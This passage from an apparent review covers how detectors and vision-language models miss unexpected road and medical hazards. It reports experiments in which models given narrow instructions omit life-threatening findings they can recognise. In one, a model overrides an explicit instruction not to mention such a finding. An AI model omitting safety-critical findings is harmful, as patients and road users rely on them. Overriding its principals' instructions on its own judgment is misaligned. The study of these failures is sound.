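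They then tested four open-vocabulary detectors (Grounding DINO, YOLO-World, MDETR and OmDet-Turbo) and Faster R-CNN, which has a closed label set. A detection counted if its score was at least 0.1 and its intersection over union with the true box was above 0.5. Faster R-CNN missed 142 of the 179 real obstacles, as expected, since it has no labels for most of them. Grounding DINO did much better, but its result depended heavily on the prompt.

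| Prompt | Real obstacles missed by Grounding DINO (of 179) | False alarms by Grounding DINO on the same images | Inpainted objects missed by Grounding DINO (of 3,539) | Real obstacles missed by YOLO-World (of 179) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "object" | 25 (14%) | 1,888 | 582 (16%) | 157 (88%) |
| "object . animal . person" | 12 (7%) | 2,540 | 553 (16%) | 95 (53%) |
| "object on the street" | 17 (9%) | 2,033 | 934 (26%) | 46 (26%) |
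| "obstacle on the street" | 61 (34%) | 1,562 | 1,356 (38%) | 170 (95%) |
| "something on the street" | 79 (44%) | 2,400 | 1,921 (54%) | 139 (78%) |

Grounding DINO missed more than three times as many real obstacles when the prompt was "obstacle on the street" as when it was "object on the street", though a person would take the two phrases to mean much the same. One possible reason is that people who photograph a toy on a road caption it "toy", so the vector for "obstacle" may lie far from the vectors for most things that block a road.

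Lowering the confidence threshold would not fix this. Mütze and colleagues also measured the area under the curve of precision against detection rate, which covers all thresholds. For Grounding DINO on the real obstacles, it was 0.65 with the prompt "object" and 0.07 with "obstacle on the street", so with the second prompt the model ranked many other things above the obstacles. The effect of a prompt also depends on the model. "Object" worked well with Grounding DINO, but YOLO-World missed 88% of the obstacles with it.

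Given the prompt "object", Grounding DINO produced 1,888 false alarms on 179 images, or about 10.5 per image. Many of these detections were probably correct answers to the prompt, because only one obstacle per image had a label, and a parked car or a road sign is also an object. They would still be useless to a car because they don't indicate which of a dozen boxes to avoid.

### Blind spots in the image

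To find out why some scenes produced many misses, Mütze and colleagues made four versions of the inpainted LostAndFound images with slightly different generator settings and ranked the scenes by misses in each. The rankings correlated with one another at 0.90 to 0.96, although the inpainted objects were different every time. They correlated less strongly with misses of the real obstacles, at 0.44 to 0.61.

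Every new object in these images occupied the same place as the original obstacle, so either the scene or the position could have caused the misses. The researchers therefore chose a few scenes and painted random objects at 2,000 random positions on the road in each one, always in a box of 100 by 130 pixels. The misses formed clusters. In one scene where Grounding DINO had usually found the objects at the original position, it had great difficulty detecting objects in the lower right corner. Scenes that had looked hard contained areas where it found nearly everything. The clusters remained when the researchers painted only robots into a NuImages scene, so differences between kinds of object could not have caused them.

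Mütze and colleagues conclude that an object's position matters more than what the object is. The robot test is good evidence that position matters. It is less certain that position matters more than the type of object, because they do not report how miss rates differed between, say, animals and furniture. Changing the position also changes the object's implied size and its background. A box of fixed size implies a small object near the car and a huge one far down the road, and the background changes from asphalt to kerb or shadow. A blind spot may therefore be a place where the object is the wrong size for the scene or has too little contrast.

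The clusters also moved from scene to scene and changed with the model and the prompt, so an engineer cannot map a detector's blind spots once and correct for them. A moving car has some protection because an obstacle on the road shifts down the image and grows as the car approaches, so the obstacle may leave the blind spot in time. Tests on single images cannot measure how often this happens.

### Whether inserted objects look too artificial

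An artificial look could distort these tests, since sharp borders might make an inserted object easier to find and odd texture might make it harder. Mütze and colleagues checked the first possibility using Grounding DINO with the prompt "object on the street". When they covered the obstacles with plain white ovals, the detector found 175 of 179, and with grey ovals it found 162, so a crisp outline is evidently enough to trigger a detection. But when they pasted patches of road over the obstacles, it responded to only 1 of 16, and in 21 images where the generator had replaced the obstacle with road, it responded to none. Inpainting traces alone therefore do not seem to trigger detections, although the last two samples are small.

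With the prompt "object", Grounding DINO missed similar shares of real and inpainted obstacles, 14% and 16%. With "object on the street", it missed 9% of the real obstacles and 26% of the inpainted ones. Mütze and colleagues also calculated its average precision, using stricter rules for box overlap. With the prompt "object", this fell from 0.55 on real obstacles to 0.20 on inpainted ones. They suggest that the inpainted objects were not realistic enough.

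Another explanation is that the labels were wrong. Each inpainted object was labeled with the box of the obstacle it replaced, which the generator did not always fill. When the researchers lowered the required overlap between detected and labeled boxes from 0.5 to 0.1, the area under the curve for "object on the street" rose from 0.34 to 0.55 on inpainted objects but only from 0.36 to 0.38 on real ones. Many of the inpainted objects counted as misses were probably detected, but with boxes that did not match the old labels. The same problem could explain part of the agreement between scene rankings, since a badly fitting label would lower the score of every object painted into that scene.

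Better insertion seems to reduce the side effects that Rosenfeld and colleagues saw. In *Reference-Guided Diffusion Inpainting For Multimodal Counterfactual Generation* (2025), researchers reinserted 372 objects into driving scenes and ran BEVFusion, a detector not trained on such images, on the edited scenes. It detected the reinserted objects well, though with a score threshold of only 0.08, and its boxes around other objects barely changed. A small difference between reinserted and real objects remained.

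### Newer detectors in unfamiliar surroundings

The detectors in the elephant experiment are long out of date. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) ran related tests on five detectors, including the recent YOLO26 and RF-DETR. They moved, resized or rotated objects within COCO photographs and filled the holes left behind. Moving an object reduced average precision only slightly, to about 94% of its original level. Rotation raised misses by 94% on average and shrinking by 106%. Shrinking removes detail as well as changing the object's relation to the scene, so the 106% increase is not due to context alone.

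The mild effect of moving objects is compatible with the blind spots in Grounding DINO, because an average over many positions can hide a few bad ones. The COCO objects also belonged to classes the detectors were trained to recognize, whereas Grounding DINO had to match strange objects to a vague prompt.

Replacing the whole background did more damage. In images with a single object, a new natural background raised misses by between 90% (Deformable DETR) and 227% (Faster R-CNN), so the second detector missed more than three times as many objects as before. To rank the backgrounds, Zlotnikov and colleagues used normalized pointwise mutual information, or NPMI, which measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance:

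NPMI = log [share of images with both ÷ (share with the first × share with the second)] ÷ −log [share of images with both]

Suppose boats and harbours each appear in 10% of images. Their NPMI is 0.54 if 5% of images contain both, 0 if 1% do (the share expected by chance), and −0.33 if 0.1% do.

In the 20% of pairings with the lowest NPMI, the share of objects for which the detector produced a well-placed candidate, at any score, fell by 22.5%. When there was a candidate, its score fell by only 3.3%. These misses therefore resemble the missed chain in the earlier invented example, for which the network produced no candidate at any threshold. Non-maximum suppression can't be the general cause either, because three of the five detectors (Deformable DETR, D-FINE and RF-DETR) normally work without it.

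The loss of candidates was smallest for objects and backgrounds that occur together about as often as chance predicts, and grew again, to 9.9%, in the fifth of pairings with the highest NPMI. Zlotnikov and colleagues think that even a boat pasted into a harbour can violate narrower expectations about its lighting, size or place. They found a weaker version of the pattern in unedited COCO photographs, where detectors missed 29% to 66% more objects in the least compatible fifth than in the middle one. Editing artefacts alone are therefore unlikely to explain the pattern, but using unedited photographs brings back the confounding that editing was meant to remove, since objects in odd places may also be smaller or partly hidden.

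Neighbouring objects have a similar effect. In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared COCO photographs of objects in usual combinations, such as a toaster with a microwave, with photographs of objects in unusual ones. Grounding DINO's average precision was 57.7% for usual combinations and 51.4% for unusual ones. The gap shrank to 2.4 percentage points in scenes the researchers generated to control the layout. Other differences between the two sets of photographs may account for part of the larger gap. The generated scenes may also be too easy, because the researchers kept only those in which another network, SAM3, could find every intended object.

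The effect is much larger for some networks. In an early version of the generated scenes, people named the main object in 98.3% of images where it stood alone and 97.3% of images where it stood with objects that never accompany it in COCO. The network DINOv3, which only had to name the objects present in this test, fell from 98% to 67%. People's accuracy barely changed, so poor rendering cannot explain the drop.

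Training on edited images helps somewhat. Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained a YOLO detector with about 11,000 manipulated images added, and it missed 9% to 21% fewer objects in ordinary photographs, depending on the manipulation. Gairola and colleagues pasted objects among others they were unlikely to appear with during training. This raised the average precision of Co-DINO, a closed-set detector, from 83.3% to 92.1% on generated scenes whose objects never occur together in COCO. On real photographs, its gap between usual and unusual combinations of objects narrowed only from 9.2 to 8.8 points, so part of the gain may be specific to generated images. For larger tests, *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context* (Yang, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) provides 97,722 COCO images with inpainted objects, each labelled as fitting its scene or not.

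### Giant toothbrushes

People also rely on context, and it can make them miss things that a machine finds. In *Humans, but Not Deep Neural Networks, Often Miss Giant Targets in Scenes*, Eckstein, Koehler and colleagues (2017) gave 60 students one second to decide whether a named object, such as a toothbrush, was present in a computer-generated scene. In some scenes the object was three to four times its proper size. The students missed these giant objects more often than normal ones, even though a larger object should be easier to find. Among the 30 objects that other volunteers could easily name in isolation, the miss rate was 29% for giant objects and 16% for normal ones.

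The students' eyes often landed on the object, but even then they missed 24% of the giant objects and 12% of the normal ones. When the researchers enlarged the entire scene, so that the toothbrush was just as big on the screen but matched the sink, people found it nearly every time, so it was the mismatch with the surroundings that made the giant objects harder to find.

Eckstein and colleagues ran three networks (Faster R-CNN, R-FCN and an early YOLO) on 12 of these scenes and 31 similar ones. The networks' scores did not fall for giant objects. The test covered only toothbrushes, parking meters and computer mice, because the networks had no classes for the other targets. Newer results from Zlotnikov and colleagues are consistent with this finding. Enlarging an object reduced misses in all five detectors they tested, by 5% to 12%.

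This insensitivity to size can also lead to false identifications. Faster R-CNN gave a computer keyboard beside a hand a score of 0.5 as a mobile phone, although the keyboard was about five times as large as the hand. People shown ten photographs, five of them with such lookalikes, rarely made this kind of mistake. Eckstein and colleagues argue that the human misses are a by-product of a useful strategy of quickly ruling out anything of the wrong size. The strategy could fail for a driver when a huge inflatable toy blows onto the road. The experiment doesn't show that it would, because the students were searching for one named object and had only a second to find it.

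### Adding human expectations to a detector

In *Machine vision benefits from human contextual expectations*, Katti, Peelen and Arun (2019) tried to give networks some of this human knowledge. They showed 11 volunteers 650 scenes that contained no cars or people, and asked how likely a car or a person was to appear in each. The volunteers also drew a box to mark the most likely place and size. Their answers agreed closely. The researchers then trained a simple model to predict these answers from scenes so blurred that no object was recognizable, so they could estimate human expectations for new scenes without asking anyone.

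Finally, they combined these estimates with a network's own confidence score. The task was to decide whether a scene contained a car or a person anywhere, so the results don't show whether the network's bounding boxes improved. On scenes of the same types that the volunteers had rated, accuracy with Faster R-CNN rose from 82.4% to 86.2% for cars and from 80.6% to 82.0% for people. Over a wider range of scenes, the gain was about 1 percentage point.

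The combined system accepted some weak detections in likely scenes, including small, distant cars that the network alone had missed. It also rejected strong detections in unlikely scenes, such as a box-shaped object in a bar that the network had labeled a car. Both changes raise accuracy on ordinary photographs, but the second would also cause the system to reject a real car that had crashed into the bar.

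Katti and colleagues doubted that larger training sets would teach networks the same expectations, because such sets mostly contain the same kind of examples. However, the gain might now be smaller, since their two networks date from 2012 and 2015 and current detectors use far more of the scene.

### When context helps and when it hides a hazard

Bayes' rule shows how one piece of knowledge can have both effects. The odds that a hazard is present equal the odds suggested by the scene alone, multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the pixels:

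odds after looking = odds from context × strength of evidence

Suppose a faint line is 10 times as likely to appear in an image if a wire is there as if it is not. Between two utility poles, the odds of a wire might be 1 to 2 before looking. Seeing the line raises them to 5 to 1, a probability of 83%. In a patch of sky with no poles, the odds might start at 1 to 100 and rise only to 1 to 10, or 9%. Context helps here because the scene makes the hazard likely and the pixels alone are too weak to show whether it is there.

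For a sofa on a motorway, by contrast, the odds from context might be 1 to 10,000. Evidence of strength 200, perhaps from a blurred shape far ahead, would then leave a probability of only 2%. Closer up, the evidence might reach a strength of a million, raising the probability to 99%. An ideal observer would therefore still recognize the sofa, but late. The networks tested by Zlotnikov and colleagues did worse, failing to propose some objects that were as clear as they had been in the original photograph.

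A low probability also doesn't make an object safe to ignore. A 2% chance of a sofa ahead may justify slowing down, even if it doesn't justify an emergency stop. If the detector outputs only objects above a fixed threshold, the planning software can't make that choice.

Developers could let context raise the score of a weak candidate but never lower the score of a strong one. Poles would then help a drone find wires, and a strongly detected sofa would keep its score even on a motorway. This rule would produce more false alarms, because much of the usefulness of context comes from rejecting implausible detections. It also would not help where the network produces no candidate.

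## Experiments on salience and task instructions in vision-language models

A vision-language model can in principle mention a hazard that nobody named in advance. This depends on both its ability to find what stands out in an image when a user asks for it and its ability to mention a hazard when the user has asked about something else. These abilities are separate, so a model can be good at the first but poor at the second. In one experiment, GPT-4o almost always reported a yellow star on chest images when asked for anything unexpected, but never did when asked to count the ribs.

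### Attention in a transformer

Vision-language models are usually transformers, networks whose central operation is called "attention". At each layer, the network compares the vectors for image patches and pieces of words with one another, turns the results into weights that sum to 1, and uses these weights to mix information from many positions into each vector. A weight of 0.2 on a patch means the patch supplies a fifth of one such mixture. The network computes many mixtures, so a low weight in one doesn't mean the patch is lost. Human attention has a limited capacity, which is the usual explanation for why busy people overlook things, but the weighting in a transformer has no limit of the same kind.

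A prompt can nevertheless change which parts of an image a model treats as important. In *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang (2026) had two models predict where people would look in 4,887 scenes, with instructions either to search for an object or to view the scene freely. The predictions matched human eye movements better when the people had been given the same goal as the model. This held even in scenes without the object, so the models were not simply pointing at it. The result gives some reason to expect a narrow question to affect what a model reports, although similar output does not imply a similar mechanism.

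### Finding the odd one out

*Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious* (Dahou, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) introduces SalBench, a test built from images in which one item differs from its neighbours. The images include 2,514 synthetic seven-by-seven grids of simple shapes, in which one shape differs in colour, orientation or size. Another 2,001 are photographs of similar objects with an odd one out, which may differ in several ways at once.

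SalBench has three tasks. In the detection task, the model gets an image and a list of features, and has to name the features in which one object differs from the others. For photographs, the list is orientation, colour, focus, shape, size, location and pattern. The referring task adds the coordinates of a box around the odd object to the prompt, and the visual referring task marks the object in the image, typically with a red box. None of the tasks requires the model to output the odd object's position.

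Dahou and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine precision and detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate)

They calculate F1 for each feature and average the results. Orientation therefore counts as much as colour, even though it sets the odd object apart in only 8% of the photographs, while colour plays a part in 84%.

In the detection task, GPT-4o scored 89.2% on the synthetic grids and 47.6% on the photographs, the figure the paper highlights and describes as accuracy. Showing the model where the odd object was did not improve its score on photographs, which was 47.3% with the coordinates and 42.6% with the object marked in the image. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in naming the right features rather than finding the object. People may also notice the odd object at once but disagree about whether it differs in shape, size or pattern,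 and the main comparison includes no human score on the same task.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and later models have done better on some tests of this kind. *Saliency-R1* (2026) reports SalBench scores of 59.6 and 63.7 for two small models trained with a reward related to salience. The grids are much easier than the photographs, so these scores are comparable with GPT-4o's 47.6 only if they too come from photographs alone.

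In *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, Wick (2026) tested newer models with the kind of displays psychologists use. All the models, including GPT-4o, could tell whether a display of up to 32 letters contained a red T among black ones. Wick then placed the red T among black Ts and red Ls, so that neither colour nor shape alone identified it. With 32 letters, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 remained at 98%. In nearly all the errors, the model missed a red T that was present.

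Opus 4.8 had trouble with a display that people find easy. Wick showed it 100 displays containing only vertical bars and asked whether any bar was tilted. The model answered "yes" for 49 of them. GPT-5.5 made no errors but generated far more reasoning text for these displays than for the reverse case, in which it had to rule out a vertical bar among tilted ones. These are one researcher's results with simple shapes on a white background, so they are weak evidence of how well either model would find a chain in a street.

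Models do worse when the difference is small. In *OddGridBench*, Weng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used grids of icons in which one icon might differ in colour, be 5% to 15% larger or smaller than the rest, or be slightly rotated or out of place. People found 87% of the odd icons. The best model, Qwen3-VL-32B, found 68%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro found 49% and GPT-5 found 29%. Gemini found 83% of the icons that differed in colour, fairly close to the 91% that people found, but only 10% of those that differed in size, compared with 69% for people.

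Some of these errors came from miscounting rather than from failing to see the odd icon. The models had to give its row and column, and Weng and colleagues note that the models often miscounted even when the difference was clear. Gemini's score rose from 49% to 58% when the grids were labelled. The size differences were also subtle enough that people missed three in ten, so the test is more relevant to faint hazards than to obvious ones such as a sofa in the road.

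### Failing to see and failing to know

A model can also recognize an object but lack the knowledge needed to identify it as a hazard. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, devised a series of checks to separate failures of recognition from failures of knowledge. They asked four models factual questions about pictures, such as where an insect is native to. They first removed every question that any model could answer when given a blank white image, because such questions do not test vision.

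For each remaining picture, they checked whether the model recognized the subject by asking, for example, whether it was a pale tussock moth. They repeated the question with three wrong names, and the model passed only if it answered "yes" to the right name and "no" to the others. The wrong names are necessary because models rely heavily on text. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) gave models images and text that conflicted, and many answers copied the text.

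If a model recognized the moth but answered the original question wrongly, Vo and colleagues asked again with the moth's name in the question. A correct answer suggested that the model had the fact but could not retrieve it from the picture, while another wrong answer suggested that it lacked the fact. The researchers found failures both before and after recognition, though they caution that the checks do not prove what caused any particular error.

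The same method would also work for a hazard such as a chain across a driveway. If a model classifies the driveway as safe, a researcher could ask it whether the image shows a chain and, separately and without the image, whether a car can drive through one. Correct answers to both would suggest that the model recognized the chain and had learned that chains block cars, but did not use this information when it classified the driveway.

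Two examples in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) show the difference between seeming to miss a detail and failing to warn about a danger. In one, a user wants to invite a friend to play a piano duet "with both hands", and the picture suggests that the friend may not be able to use both. The model wrote an ordinary invitation, as if that detail were absent. In the other, the model wrote about an attempt to eat 1,000 burgers in 24 hours, so it had recognized the subject, but it didn't warn about the danger.

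### Inattentional blindness in people

People miss visible but unexpected things when they are attending to something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In 1999 the psychologists Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris showed viewers a video of players passing a basketball and asked them to count the passes by those in white. About halfway through, someone in a black gorilla suit walked across the scene. Half the viewers never noticed, according to National Geographic.

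Trafton Drew and colleagues put a picture of a gorilla into a chest scan and asked radiologists to look for lung nodules (small growths). According to the University of Utah, 83% did not notice the gorilla. Many of those who missed it had looked straight at it, so the failure was in processing what they saw.

The researchers repeated the gorilla experiment with real abnormalities that could harm a patient. They asked 50 radiologists to check seven chest scans for lung cancer, and the last scan also showed a breast mass and an abnormal lymph node. Two-thirds missed the mass and a third missed the lymph node. National Geographic's article argues that the same narrow attention makes expert radiologists useful. A radiologist who gave equal weight to every part of a scan would probably find fewer nodules.

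### Counting ribs

Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, looked for a similar effect in AI models by giving a model the same material with two different instructions. The size of the effect is the difference between two reporting rates:

gap = rate of reporting under an open instruction − rate of reporting under a narrow instruction

An object counts towards the gap only if the model's response to the open instruction includes it. If a model's responses omit a faint object under every instruction, the model may be unable to detect it, so the omission during a narrow task is not evidence that the task caused the model to miss the object.

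For the image experiment, Shin took 12 chest images and added either a yellow star or a translucent disc, on the left or the right, which gave 48 altered images. Each object was 4% as wide as the image. The narrow instruction was to count the pairs of ribs carefully, and the open one was to "describe everything you see, including anything unexpected or artificial". Shin also tested the models on the unaltered images to find out how often they reported an object that was not there.

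| Model | Star reported, open instruction | Star reported, counting ribs | Object reported where there was none, open instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | 0% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79% | 0% | 9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 50% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88% | 54% | 18% |

GPT-4o gave valid answers to both instructions for 22 of the star images. It mentioned the star in 21 of them under the open instruction and in none while counting ribs. The disc gave similar results. The two GPT models never reported it while counting, and Sonnet reported it 70% of the time.

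No model reported a non-existent object while counting ribs. Under the open instruction, GPT-4o reported one in 4 of 11 unaltered images, so a few of its correct reports may have been lucky guesses. Shin corrected for this with d′, a standard measure of how well an observer separates cases with an object from cases without one, where 0 means guessing. GPT-4o scored 1.38 and the other models between 1.74 and 2.32, so all four could detect the objects to some extent.

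The open instruction, however, was to look for something unexpected or artificial, which is a strong hint when the image contains a star. A plain request to describe the image would have been a fairer comparison and might have produced a smaller gap. Shin also told the models that the images were synthetic research material, so that they would not refuse to discuss medical images. That gave them little reason to treat a star as a danger worth mentioning.

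The sample was also effectively smaller than 48 images. Shin later found that the 12 originals included an anatomical drawing, a photograph of X-ray equipment and two duplicates, leaving eight different radiographs. With only those eight, GPT-4o's gap for the star was still 94 percentage points, but some of the differences for the Claude models were no longer statistically significant.

Shin, the study's only author, had two language models, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, judge whether each answer mentioned the object. The judges agreed closely, and Shin checked a selection of their decisions. Both judges were also among the models tested, but leaving out Haiku's judgements of its own answers changed no rate by more than 5 percentage points. This kind of judging is probably adequate for a yellow star but less reliable for medical findings. When Shin used real X-rays with no added objects,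 one model reported an enlarged heart when asked an open question but omitted it when asked to count ribs. Shin could not measure how common this was because the judges disagreed too often and the models refused too often.

An open instruction can only recover what the model can recognize. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) tested models on medical images of unusual anatomy and tried nine further prompts, varying the wording, structure and constraints. None closed the gap between the models' performance on unusual and typical images. In Mütze and colleagues' street scenes, by contrast, the wording of the prompt changed which objects a detector could find at all.

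### Findings written out in words

Shin's other experiments used text alone. Each of 64 radiology descriptions mentioned a lung nodule and a life-threatening finding, such as a tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air presses on the heart and lungs. Because the life-threatening finding was written out, a model could not miss it through poor vision.

When asked to report all clinically significant findings, the four models mentioned the dangerous one almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the dangerous finding in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Sonnet in 48% and Haiku in 53%. When told to report only the nodule, no model ever mentioned the dangerous finding.

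The lowest of these figures may be somewhat too low, because the judges read only the first 1,500 characters of each answer. When Shin repeated the nodule work-up three weeks later with judges who read the full answers, the two GPT models mentioned the finding in 19% to 20% of cases. The models may have changed in the meantime, so the character limit is only one possible reason for the difference. The omissions did not come from failure at the assigned task. Both GPT models completed the work-up in about nine cases out of ten, and in roughly seven out of ten they completed it but omitted the dangerous finding.

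Shin then varied the number of questions about the nodule. With one question, answers averaged 189 characters and almost never mentioned the other finding. With three questions, the average rose to 1,046 characters and Haiku mentioned the finding in 88% of cases, but the GPT models still never did. Short answers may leave no room for extra remarks, which would explain Haiku's results but not those of the GPT models.

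Shin compared three flagship models on 24 of these written scenarios. Under the narrow instructions, Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned the dangerous finding in 83% to 96% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 0% to 9% and GPT-5 in none. Many of GPT-5's answers were empty because it had used up its output allowance on reasoning, so its result for the nodule work-up rests on only nine scenarios. Opus 4.8 still mentioned the finding in 96% of cases when Shin explicitly forbade it and told the model that any mention would count as a failure.

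This does not show that Opus 4.8 would mention a hazard that appeared only in an image. The same model can be unreliable about what a picture contains, as it was with *Wick's* tilted bars. Models can also respond differently to the same danger in words and in pictures. In one example from *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026), a user asks about jumping in front of a train. All the open models answered helpfully when the question contained the word "train", but gave useless replies when it said "this" and only the picture showed the train. One model objected that it was just a photograph.

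### A child in front of the lead vehicle

Shin's driving test also used written scenarios, 36 in all, each pairing one of six descriptions of a vehicle ahead with one of six hazards, such as a child entering the road. The same four models from the rib-counting test received one of three instructions: report the lead vehicle's status, report only the lead vehicle and mention nothing else, or report all hazards.

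| Instruction | Dangerous finding mentioned, radiology | Hazard mentioned, driving |
|---|---|---|
| Open | about 100% | about 100% |
| Narrow | 8% to 53% | 58% to 97% |
| Narrow, with other remarks forbidden | 0% | 8% to 33% |

The models omitted fewer hazards in the driving scenarios, which Shin attributes to the greater salience of a child in the road. That is plausible, but the two sets also differ in how closely the hazard relates to the question. A child in the road is directly relevant to what the vehicle ahead is about to do, so a model can mention the child while answering the question. A collapsed lung has much less to do with the size and shape of a nodule. A test of salience would need to keep the question the same and vary only how striking the hazard is.

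Most driving software doesn't use prompts like these. A detector with a closed label set is closer to a model given the strictest instruction, because it can't report anything outside its list. Shin's results are more relevant to a vision-language model that watches a street camera for one purpose, such as counting cars, while smoke drifts across the picture.

### Whether the model is merely obeying

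Shin defends calling a model blind when it reports only the nodule, against the objection that the model was just following instructions. Instructions cause human omissions too, Shin argues, since viewers miss the gorilla because somebody told them to count passes. Shin also cites a case in which eleven of twelve ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity after being asked to rule out melanoma. On this view, obedience is how a narrow task produces the omission, rather than a rival explanation for it. Shin adds that obedience makes the danger worse, because a model will leave out more if it follows a badly chosen question more faithfully.

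The reply is convincing about safety, since an unreported collapsed lung is just as dangerous to the patient when the model was following instructions. It is less convincing about how closely models resemble people. Viewers who miss the gorilla say when asked afterwards that they didn't see it, though nobody had told them not to mention it. A model may have processed the finding and left it out because the instruction excluded it. Opus 4.8 did nearly the opposite, writing that it could not ethically ignore a critical finding despite the request to discuss only the nodule.

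The strength of the objection depends on the instruction. It fully explains the results when Shin forbade any other remark. It explains less of the rib-counting results, because that instruction did not forbid other remarks, although a star on a synthetic image hardly needs a warning. The objection is weakest for the nodule work-up, because a radiologist who noticed a tension pneumothorax while assessing a nodule would report it without being asked.

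Asking the model afterwards whether it had noticed anything else would not settle the question, because the model can process the image again, while a human viewer has only a memory of the video. Vo and colleagues' work suggests a better test. They trained small classifiers on a model's internal vectors to predict, before the model answered, whether it would recognize the subject of an image. If a similar classifier could detect the star in the vectors of a model that was counting ribs, this would show that the image encoding had preserved the star and that the omission came later. The test requires access to the model's internals, which outside researchers lack for GPT-4o and Claude.

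Shin's main experiments also never combined a natural hazard with an image. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used real photographs with everyday questions, and the best of its 18 models gave a suitable warning in only 57% of the unsafe cases. The study had no open instruction for comparison, so its result does not distinguish hazards the models could not recognize from hazards they recognized but did not mention.

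### A second model as critic

Shin also tested a remedy in which a second model checks the first one's report. GPT-4o mini wrote a report on the nodule in each of 24 written scenarios and never mentioned the dangerous finding. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then received each report, the original description, and an instruction to flag any critical finding the report omitted. It flagged the missing finding in all 24 cases. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 86%.

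To check whether the critic would object to everything, Shin gave it 24 scenarios with no dangerous finding. It raised a false alert in three (12.5%), none for an invented acute condition. One alert was about the follow-up recommended for the nodule, and the other two were about reassuring statements missing from the report.

A false-alert rate of 12.5% may still be too high for routine use. Suppose 100 of 10,000 reports omit a critical finding. A critic that catches all 100 would also raise about 1,240 false alerts among the other 9,900, so only about one alert in 13 would be genuine. Hospital staff might accept that for life-threatening findings, but they might also start to ignore the alerts.

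The critic had an easy task because the missing finding was written in the description it received. A critic for a street camera would have to work from the image and could flag only the hazards it detected there. If both models failed to detect the same faint cable, the critic would not flag the omission. An operator could reduce that risk by using a critic with a different image encoder or giving it data from another sensor, but Shin's experiment tested neither option.

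## Training data and benchmarks for unexpected road obstacles

How well a network detects a hazard depends largely on its training images and their labels. Driving datasets contain few unusual obstacles, and annotators often fail to label even ordinary cars. Researchers have responded by building networks that mark anything outside the known classes, and test sets that show toys, pallets and animals on roads. On some of these test sets, the best networks now find nearly all obstacle pixels with few false alarms, but the sets hardly cover hanging obstacles, smoke or water.

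### Rare objects and missing classes

Much of this research uses Cityscapes, a collection of street images from European cities. According to *RbA* (2022), it has 2,975 training images and 19 classes. If one street image in 10,000 showed a chain across the road, a random sample of 2,975 images would have about a 26% chance of including at least one. Larger collections help, but labelling them is expensive. *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) reports that nuScenes, a large driving collection, took about 7,937 hours and $100,000 to label.

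If a chain does appear, annotators with a closed label set have no label for it. A detector learns to treat the unlabelled chain as background. A segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel, usually skips unlabelled pixels during training, so it learns nothing about the chain. On the road, it must still assign each of the chain's pixels to one of its 19 classes.

*The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) shows a segmentation network that confidently labelled a tiger "person". That mistake might do no harm, because a car should stop for either, but labelling an obstacle "road" is dangerous.

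### Audits of driving datasets

Annotators also miss objects that belong to a labelled class. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) describes how researchers relabelled 97 images from KITTI, a driving dataset published in 2012. They added 430 boxes, more than four per image, 425 of them for cars. Most of the missing cars were largely hidden, far away or cut off by the edge of the image. KITTI also has "don't care" areas, which developers normally ignore in training and scoring, so some of the omissions may be harmless.

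*From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) reports that at least 18% of KITTI's pedestrian annotations were missing or inaccurate. Software can help find such errors, but the paper's method overlooked up to 66% of them. The researchers also found that poor-quality corrections can introduce more errors than they remove.

*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) points out that the number of missing boxes depends partly on the overlap threshold. If an annotator's box has an intersection over union of 0.4 with the correct one, the correct box counts as missing at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.3 the annotator's box counts as misplaced instead.

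Annotators sometimes miss objects that are close and easy to see. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) found errors in 32 of 46 scenes from a public Lyft driving dataset, including missing labels for clearly visible vehicles near the recording car. In a private dataset, the researchers' software found a nearby motorcycle that an internal audit had missed. *Estimating label quality and errors in semantic segmentation data via any model* (2023) found cars and stretches of road that Cityscapes annotators had left unlabelled.

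These audits count unlabelled objects only if their class is on the label list, so they leave out chains, which have no class. Leaving some cars unlabelled probably harms training less than having no class for chains, because the network still trains on thousands of correctly labelled cars.

### Scoring how well a pixel fits the known classes

Anomaly segmentation marks the pixels that belong to none of the training classes. The simplest method adds one step to an ordinary segmentation network. For each pixel, the network calculates a number called a logit for every class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

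probability of a class = e^(logit of that class) ÷ sum of e^(logit) over all classes

anomaly score = 1 − highest class probability

The table shows three invented pixels for a network with the classes road, car and person.

| Pixel | Logits (road, car, person) | Probabilities | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightly patterned sofa | 2, 1.5, 1 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 | 0.49 |
| Grey box that resembles asphalt | 6, 1, 0 | 0.99, 0.01, 0.00 | 0.01 |
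| Edge of an ordinary car | 3, 3, 0 | 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 | 0.51 |

With a threshold of 0.3, the software marks the sofa but misses the grey box. It also marks the edge of the car, where one pixel covers both car and road. Raising the threshold enough to remove this false alarm would make the software miss the sofa too.

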